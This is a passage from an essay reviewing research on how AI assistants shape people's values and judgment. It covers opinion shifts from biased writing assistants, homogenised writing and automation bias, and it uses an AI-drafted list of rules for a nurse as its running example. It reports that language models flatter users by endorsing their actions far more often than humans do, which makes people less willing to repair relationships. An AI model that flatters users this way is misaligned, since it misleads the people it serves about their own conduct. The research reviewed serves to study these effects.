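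Other participants changed their minds, sometimes for good reasons. A few realised that they had misread the questionnaire. One woman had said that she cared about nature, but when the AI rated this value low for her, she conceded that she did little about it. She kept the value but now distinguished between caring and acting. The man who gave way on national security also thought the AI had noticed something he preferred not to admit, a wish to be rich that "kind of leaks through" when he talked about his PhD.

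Nobody can tell from the interviews which of these people learned something about themselves and which just accepted an explanation because it was fluent. Yun and colleagues suggest using such portraits for self-knowledge, but acknowledge that this assumes a stable self to discover, when the conversation may be helping to build it.

### From having a view to judging a suggestion

Better evidence that an AI can change opinions comes from experiments in which it suggests text while people write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) summarises the best-known one, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Those with the assistant were twice as likely as the others to write a paragraph agreeing with it,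 and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens by analysing 1,291 writing sessions from that experiment and interviewing 19 new participants while replaying a recording of each person's session. Writers normally begin by searching their memories, but here a suggestion appeared whenever they paused for a second or two, and they stopped to read it. They then considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. Most accepted a suggestion if it roughly matched their view, or merely didn't contradict it. They made it their own by adding an example from their lives or changing a few words, but usually kept the original idea.

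One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up listing harms because the AI's suggestions "weren't wrong." That is a weak reason to include them, since many things are true of social media, and the AI's selection determined which of them this person wrote about. Even people who disliked the suggestions often spent their time arguing against them, so the AI still set the topic. Most felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose from ideas they never saw.

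The nurse is in the same position when she reads ten finished rules. She can cross out any that are wrong, but a rule can easily be true of her without being one of the ten things that matter most to her. Loyalty to her colleagues may be missing, and nothing on the list would remind her of it. The comparison is limited because the experiment used an early model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and it measured opinions right after writing, on a subject that isn't central to most people's lives.

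*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary assistants with no deliberate bias. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

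Over 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in their own words. They also seemed more hopeful and less angry. Most writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their politics look more extreme, but a warning that it tends to do so didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

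This can support either side. The writers may have approved text that misrepresented them, or they may have had firm views but lacked the skill to express them, so that their own paragraphs were less accurate. Readers' impressions can't show which is true, and Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' opinions changed. They did find that the distortion in readers' impressions was smaller when the writer supplied more. Across the rating scales, it averaged 10.5 points when the AI had only a number showing how far the writer agreed, and about half that, 5 or 6 points, when it revised the writer's full paragraph.

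People may not feel that AI-written text is theirs, even when it is based on their own material. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants got AI drafts based on passages they had highlighted while reading. They relied on the AI more than a comparison group did, edited less, and reported less autonomy and ownership. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) had 28 people, nearly all graduate students, write about something stressful, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in a more constructive light. This eased negative feelings for most participants, but the new version felt less true to who they were and closer to who they hoped to be.

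Those participants had just written the original and could compare the two versions, but the nurse has no original to compare with her list. If the list describes a calmer and firmer person than she is, she may mistake an aspiration for a description of herself. It might be a good aspiration, but following it would mean changing herself, which is a different decision from acting on values she already has.

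### Agreement that looks like confirmation

An assistant can also distort a value by agreeing too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

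Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such agreement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined the conflict. People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more inclined to return to it, and some described it as objective or fair. In one experiment, the reply swayed participants equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a person.

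The experiments compared an AI that agreed with one that disapproved and included no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than praise making them surer. They also concerned verdicts on single incidents, whereas a set of rules can turn such a verdict into a policy. If the nurse complains about a colleague who calls too often and the assistant takes her side, she may feel justified that evening but apologise the next day. If the assistant also writes "I don't let other people's emergencies become mine", she can use that principle to conclude that she has nothing to apologise for.

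The researchers noticed that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This matters for a list of values because the assistant has heard only the nurse's side of the story.

### The same values for many people

Sycophancy would give each user back her own leanings, which should make users' lists of values differ, while the habits of a widely used model would make the lists more alike. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found signs of both effects in 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to label the values that Claude's replies expressed or implied, and found 3,307. A few were far more common than the rest, led by helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). The values that users stated were more evenly spread, and the most common, authenticity,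 appeared in only 3.8%.

When Claude supported a user who had stated a value, it voiced the same value in 20.1% of cases. It resisted the user's values in only 5.4% of responses. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were especially common in relationship advice. The nurse's six o'clock rule is a healthy boundary. She may have it because she needs it, or because the assistant tends to recommend boundaries to people who complain about others' demands.

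Similar advice isn't necessarily bad. A good counsellor might recommend boundaries to a hundred exhausted nurses and be right about most of them. Huang and colleagues used Claude models to label Claude's conversations, which may have influenced their findings, and they couldn't tell whether the user or the assistant had brought up a value first. Their results describe how one company's models responded in early 2025 but don't show that users adopted the values expressed.

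The writing experiments are more direct evidence that AI makes people's statements alike. Readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues rated AI-assisted paragraphs as more similar to each other on 22 of 29 measures, from political stance to the writer's apparent income. With AI, writers whose own paragraphs had sounded least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than three. Models from all three companies shifted the writing in much the same direction, so switching assistants would not have helped. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people who wrote with AI covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

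Hesitation can be part of a value. Someone who writes "I think I should probably be there for people at work, within reason" is expressing doubt about how far the duty goes. If an AI rewrites the sentence to sound more confident, it removes that doubt, even though "within reason" may have been the most accurate part.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that the sameness is not inevitable. Participants wrote with an AI about personal subjects such as a favourite memory or food. In the basic condition, 84.6% of the responses were generically positive, compared with only 3.4% when participants first saw a description of the AI's values and 50% when they saw those values next to their own. People may relax once they see how much they have in common with the system, though the experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference.

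### Borrowed words

Someone could object that none of this is specific to AI, since nobody invents words like "loyalty" or "burnout". Taylor himself argues in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that people can only work out who they are in conversation with others, using a language they inherited. If borrowed wording made a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have authentic values.

Borrowed wording can also reveal what a person couldn't see without it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her and pressing himself against her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't explain why she had left, and the office turned her down. She later met with other women who had similar stories, and they tried several names for what had happened,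 including "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but none felt right. Then someone suggested "sexual harassment", which described what had happened to all of them, and they agreed on it at once.

An AI assistant could help someone express a value they already hold. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, cites work in which AI writing assistants helped adolescents put their values and experiences into words. The nurse might likewise read "I want to be asked, not assumed" and realise that it describes what has bothered her for years. It would be unreasonable to tell her to distrust the sentence just because a machine wrote it.

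The reply rebuts the claim that AI-written values can't be a person's own, but it doesn't show that any particular draft is accurate. The women in Wood's group had experiences to compare with each phrase, and they rejected several before accepting one. The writers in the experiments, however, accepted most of what they were offered, and the participants in Sweden defended statements they had rejected minutes earlier. Discovering one's values would produce a feeling of recognition, but people can have the same feeling about a horoscope.

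### Telling discovery from implantation

If the nurse already held a value, it should help explain choices she made before she read the draft, including ones she never mentioned to the assistant. Suppose the draft describes her as putting her evenings before work. If she has spent years cheerfully staying late to sit with frightened patients, that description is probably wrong, or at least too broad. It may be right if she stayed late only when her manager pressed her and resented it each time. This check is imperfect because people remember selectively, and a persuasive description can make them more likely to recall memories that fit it.

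Another sign is whether she would have accepted a different draft just as readily, such as one saying that she is someone colleagues can always call. If she would have liked both, her approval of the first is little evidence that it describes her accurately. She can still prefer one on reflection, but she is then choosing a value rather than describing one she already held.

Neither sign shows whether she should keep the value. People can have good reasons to adopt a new value or drop an old one. Reflective endorsement, which means still accepting a value after informed thought, is meant to cover both cases. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed a related standard, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. The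 nurse meets this standard if she would still think the six o'clock rule is right after learning that the assistant filled gaps with its usual advice, never heard her colleagues' side, and wrote ten rules because she asked for ten.

Endorsement can fail in several ways, though. She has to judge the rule by her other values, and if the draft has already changed those, she will approve of the rule because of that change. Explaining why she endorses it may strengthen her attachment to it, as giving arguments did for the people whose political answers Strandberg and colleagues had altered. A general warning that an AI may have distorted the text is not enough either, since such warnings made no difference for the political writers. She would need to know what the draft left out, which she can't easily learn from the draft.

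Her endorsement of a rule is more convincing if she could have rejected it. If she kept four of the ten rules, rewrote three and threw out the rest because they didn't fit particular evenings she remembered, there is some reason to trust the four. This review works best before she starts following the list, because after she has left calls unanswered for a year, her behaviour will match the rule whether or not it described her when the assistant wrote it.

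## Automation complacency when no answer can be checked

The nurse can't learn from a careful review in March whether a rule will fit the call she gets in June. She has to judge that when the call comes, and according to the fourth premise, people stop judging once they have a rule. The best evidence comes from two related subjects, cockpit automation and chatbots, where researchers knew the right answers and could count people's mistakes. Nobody can do that for the nurse, so her mistakes are harder to catch.

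### Two ways of relying too much on a machine

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually seems right. Automation bias means favouring the machine's answer over other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when the automated task competes with other tasks for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

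Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a driver misses her exit because the satnav didn't announce it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

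In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Each of 80 students flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all.

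Half of the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

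These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved their overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The nurse's six o'clock rule could likewise help her on most evenings and fail her on a few. But every event in the simulator counted equally, whereas ignoring one colleague in crisis may matter more than refusing a dozen rota requests.

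### Training, accountability and a second person

In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some learned in training that they must verify each one. None of these remedies significantly reduced either kind of error.

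Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them worked better. Students who got this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, which is understandable because those events came with no instruction to check.

Accountability also helped. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It matters what people have to justify, though. The nurse may think harder about the next call if she has to explain to her sister why she left one unanswered, but she has no reason to if she only asks herself whether she kept her rules.

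### Film questions and the end of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether having an AI available makes people less willing to decline to answer a question. In five experiments, 3,132 people tried to answer the same six questions about films, including what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo* and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

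The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be wrong, so they chose questions about visual details that online text seldom mentions. A language model trained on such text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. For example, it said Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. In the experiments after the first, participants who consulted the AI saw one of three wrong answers that the researchers had recorded from it.

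The most quoted results come from different experiments, although The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents them together:

- In an experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it.
- Among all participants with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.
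- In the only experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, again with no money at stake.

People who could consult the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. In another experiment, where the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, people with no money at stake declined only 1% of the time.

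Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants may have had good reason to expect it to be right. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the one about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably trust an AI about films. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge not knowing whether people would give up answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

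### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a similar problem they call cognitive surrender, in which a person accepts an AI's answer as her own without thinking it through. This differs from offloading a task, where the person uses a tool to help but keeps reasoning.

Across three experiments, 1,372 participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation each time.

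In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. This gap is large by convention (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). People with AI were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it understates the effect on people who opened the chat because it includes those who never did.

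The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, about as long as the nurse has before her phone stops ringing. Of these participants, those who used the AI at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct and only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They still followed most of the wrong advice they received, but they rejected 42.3% of it, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

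### The seven o'clock call as an automation error

The nurse's phone rings at seven and shows the name of someone from the ward. The caller and the hour are enough for her to apply the rule "no work requests after six," so she has no reason to look for any other fact. She lets the phone ring and goes back to cooking dinner. This scene roughly parallels the flight simulator.

| In the simulator | On the evening of the call |
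|---|---|
| The gauges and map, which show what is happening | The colleague's voice and words, and what the nurse knows about her |
| The aid that announces events and gives instructions | The list of ten rules |
| The alarm | The match between the call and the six o'clock rule |
| The reading that a student overlooks | The colleague's distress |
| The researchers' record of every error | Nothing |

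Letting the phone ring is an error of commission, because the nurse follows an instruction that is contradicted by information she could have got by answering. She is also tired and busy with dinner, and in laboratory studies divided attention leads to complacency.

The nurse can also make errors of omission. Suppose a colleague stops eating lunch with the others and grows quiet. None of her ten rules prompts her to ask what is wrong. That does no harm if she thinks of the list as ten reminders, but if she has come to treat it as a full account of what she cares about, she may take the absence of a rule to mean there is no problem. Skitka's results suggest that this error would be the harder of the two to prevent, since none of the remedies in the later experiment reduced it.

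A list can also affect what the nurse notices before she starts weighing anything. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) criticise Shaw and Nave for treating AI as a third system alongside intuition and deliberation. They prefer to describe it as a "System 0", which shapes the material that people then think about. Her list does this when it makes her ask whether the call counts as work.

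### Why an error about values is harder to notice

Every experiment described here had an answer key, which showed whether the gauge was in the red zone or that Monica drives a Toyota. Many questions people bring to assistants have none. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* mentions Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer who used Claude to help decide whether to leave her job. She couldn't look up the right answer afterwards. The nurse can't either, so she will never get the immediate feedback that may have helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject bad advice.

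Her mistake also leaves little trace. When a student in the simulator missed a gauge, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the student might never have known, but the computer recorded the miss. Nothing records the nurse's mistake when her phone stops ringing and her evening returns to normal. She may regret it only weeks later, or never if her values have changed.

The list also has her name on it, and the nurse thinks of it as a description of herself, whereas the students knew that the aid was a separate device with its own faults. When she feels torn, she can therefore conclude that she is failing to live up to her values rather than that the list is wrong about them. A list based on complaints about saying yes too often might include the rule "guilt is not a reason to say yes." She could then dismiss her doubts as the habit she is trying to break.

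Finally, the rule is usually right. If nearly all of the nurse's evening calls are about the rota, she gets months of evidence that following the rule is safe. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught far fewer of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A written rule never varies, so she may have little to remind her that it can fail.

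### Where the comparison breaks down

A chatbot gives a new answer each time, often with a persuasive explanation, and the user can't predict it, but the nurse knows exactly what her rule is before the phone rings. She can think in advance about when it will go wrong, which nobody could do with Step 3.5 Flash's answers about turtles. The chatbot experiments therefore apply more to the evening she asked for the list than to the evening of the call.

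On that first evening, she could have said that she wanted more rest but didn't know how much of her time she owed her colleagues. Instead, she accepted the definite rule the assistant offered. Marcoccia and colleagues found people giving up this kind of "I don't know." People may not give up uncertainty about values as easily as uncertainty about films, because they have more reason to care about being right. But they also can't easily prove the assistant's answer about values wrong.

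The simulator is a better model for the call itself, since the nurse has an instruction to follow and can get better information. But its error rates don't apply to her. The students were earning course credit in a single session, and the researchers decided how often the aid would fail. The nurse cares about her colleague far more than anyone cares about a simulated gauge, and she may well pick up the phone, though nobody knows how often someone in her position would.

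The nurse's better information is also less reliable than the students' was. They knew the gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was plainly a mistake. A voice on the phone can mislead, and a manager can make a staffing gap sound like an emergency. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that apparent complacency often results from a more complicated decision under uncertainty. The nurse may suspect that her colleague is upset and still decide that the rule is a better guide than her own tired impression. That could be reasonable, but someone watching her let the phone ring couldn't tell it from carelessness.

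Unlike the students, she can also change the instruction. She could cross out "work requests" and write "rota work" in a few seconds, but an error she hasn't noticed gives her no reason to. Reviewing the list each month would help only partly, because she would be judging it by the calls she remembers. She would remember the manager she was glad to refuse, and perhaps a colleague she felt bad about, but she wouldn't know what the other callers had wanted.

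Unease is a more promising safeguard. Hardly anyone feels uneasy about getting a turtle's colour wrong, and the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles felt right, but the nurse may feel a pang as the phone stops ringing, and this could make her call back. However, she probably feels a similar pang every time she refuses her manager, because she has said yes to him for years. If she acts on every pang, she loses the rule's protection, and if she learns to ignore them, she will ignore the one that matters. She can do better by asking what the feeling is about. She may be worried that her manager will think less of her, but if she is worried about how her colleague will get through the night, she should call back.

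## Whether judgment weakens when it is not used

To ask what her unease is about, the nurse must still be able to tell worry about her manager's opinion from worry about her colleague. According to the fifth premise, people lose this kind of ability when they let a rule decide for them, which makes them worse at noticing when the rule gives the wrong answer. In a US survey described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians had a similar worry, that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI.

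### Lapses, losses and skills never learned

A person who relies on an aid can make mistakes without having lost any ability. The errors of the students in the flight simulator were lapses of this kind. They missed events while the aid was running, but nobody then took it away to test whether they could still read the gauges. Deskilling is a lasting loss of ability from lack of practice, and it can be seen only when the aid is gone and the person does worse than she once did. Someone who had the aid from the start may never have acquired the skill.

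The nurse may let the phone ring because of her rule, although she would have judged well whether to answer if she had stopped to think. That is a lapse, and a reminder might prevent the next one. If she throws the list away after a year and no longer knows how to make that decision, she has lost a skill and needs practice. A newly qualified colleague who copies the list in her first month on the ward may never learn the skill, so she needs someone to teach her.

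A chatbot can go offline, but the nurse carries the rules in her head, so it is less clear what would count as taking the aid away from her. The nearest equivalent is a case that no rule covers, such as a patient's son asking for her private number to keep in touch after his mother's death.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made the best-known case that automation can weaken moral ability. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applies it to soldiers whose machines choose targets for them. The argument has five steps:

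1. Acting well reliably takes moral skill, which includes seeing what a situation calls for and adapting to it.
2. People acquire this skill by making moral judgments repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone who already does it well, and by learning from their successes and mistakes.
3. They can do this only if they meet occasions on which the judgment is theirs to make.
4. Automation removes these occasions by making the judgment for them.
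5. So, unless they practise elsewhere, they will lose the skill or never acquire it.

Vallor argues that people become qualified to overrule a decision by making many decisions like it. Armies often promise to keep a human in charge who can veto what the machine decides, but the machine has taken away the practice that person would need. The usual advice to follow personal rules but make exceptions when necessary has the same weakness, because the nurse can recognise an exception only if she knows how to weigh a call.

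Vallor also points out that an army could reduce judgment to formulas without machines, by giving officers templates and decision trees to spare them complicated moral reasoning. The nurse's list is more like a template than a drone, so the argument applies to it. But it would apply equally to a list she had written herself, so the worry is more about rules in general than about AI.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt, since a list may remove very few occasions for using judgment. Vallor calls whether judgment is lost "an empirical question" that depends on how people use a particular technology. Computers have freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and fears in the 1920s that the telephone would ruin people's capacity for moral interaction now look silly.

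Ryle raised a different difficulty in *On Forgetting the Difference Between Right and Wrong* (1958). People forget facts and get rusty at skills, but it sounds absurd to say that someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. Ryle explained that knowing the difference includes caring about it, so a person who stops caring has changed rather than forgotten something. This is compatible with Vallor's account, in which virtue requires the right motives as well as skill. If the nurse stops caring about her colleagues, her problem is not a lack of practice. But she could still care about them and get rusty at hearing how bad things are or guessing what would help.

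### Colonoscopies without the AI

The most cited evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopies, bowel examinations in which endoscopists look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The 19 endoscopists had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and once the AI was introduced, they had it on some days but not on others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall of six points.

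The study was observational and compared two short periods in one country, so a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the fall. Even if the AI caused it, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. Endoscopists still averaged about 34 colonoscopies without AI in those three months, compared with about 42 in the three months before. Doctors who have done thousands of procedures are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like that quickly. The researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were using less of it, and Vallor's third and fourth steps had little to do with the result.

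*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 13 Norwegian endoscopists who did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The rates before and after did not differ significantly in either group. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

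This contrary result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary improvement could hide a small loss. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

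The two results may also be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect of AI may therefore fade once people stop using it. Pedersen's team also cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI, though the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

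The nurse's situation is more like the Polish one, since her list settles some decisions and leaves others to her. If she reacts as those doctors may have, she will pay less attention to the decisions the list doesn't settle, and her attention will recover if she gives up the list.

### Fractions and reading after help from GPT-5

A randomised trial can show more clearly whether help from an AI causes worse performance later. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such trials with 1,222 Americans, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the right answer if asked, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty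 for wrong answers.

| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, no earlier AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer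 statistically significant.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, but the participants who had worked alone had just had more practice, and those who had used the AI may have become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working one out feels like more effort. This seems the most likely way for their result to apply to the nurse. After months of having an answer ready whenever the phone rings, she may find it tiring to think about a call that no rule covers, and settle for whichever rule comes closest. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

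### A month of spotting fake news

Telling real news from fake is closer to everyday judgment than working with fractions is. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 adults from the US and UK through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four pictures with headlines by themselves, discussed the same four with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new ones by themselves. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot's help.

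The most often quoted figure is a 15.3-point fall in unaided accuracy between the first session and the last, measured on new items that people judged straight after talking to the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people had not used the chatbot for two weeks, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and the confidence interval (from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7) includes zero. The start-of-session measure is the better test of a lasting loss, because tiredness or recent reliance on the chatbot could explain mistakes at the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions.

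The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. Participants might have become bored and careless over three sessions anyway, and 38 of the original 105 dropped out or failed attention checks. The study does show fairly well that people didn't improve over the month, even though the chatbot had discussed 12 items with each of them and argued for the right answers. Eighteen of the remaining 67 still came to feel that it was teaching them. If the nurse feels wiser after a few months with her list, that feeling is poor evidence of whether her judgment has improved or weakened.

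### Accountants, auditors and new programmers

The clearest cases of forgetting involve much longer use and much more routine work. In 2018 research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, a group of accountants had used automated software that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. They had stopped doing those tasks altogether, which Vallor's argument requires, while the Polish endoscopists had kept working unaided on some days.

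In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed that professionals who rely on intelligent decision aids for a long time would lose expertise. Carlin Dowling, Stewart Leech and Robyn Moroney tested this in 2008 by comparing auditors who had long used different kinds of audit software. Those with more restrictive software, which left them fewer choices about how to proceed, showed weaker knowledge. The study did not assign auditors to software at random, so differences in how firms hired and trained people could explain the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the design of an aid matters. The rule "No work requests after six" is restrictive because it leaves the nurse almost nothing to decide, whereas a prompt such as "who needs me tonight, and why?" would leave the judgment to her.

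People who start with an aid may never learn to do what it does for them. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers an unfamiliar coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people need that skill when an aid fails. The newly qualified nurse who copies her colleague's list might likewise learn to apply the six o'clock rule without learning to notice when it goes wrong.

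### What the paper on managers offers

*A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack, *Academy of Management Review*, 2026) is about practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, the paper argues that managers who hand their thinking to AI may gradually lose moral insight, knowledge of their own workplace and the know-how to get things done. It calls this "epistemic de-skilling" and predicts it mainly where managers are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. They then stop asking questions and looking for other points of view, and so stop learning from experience.

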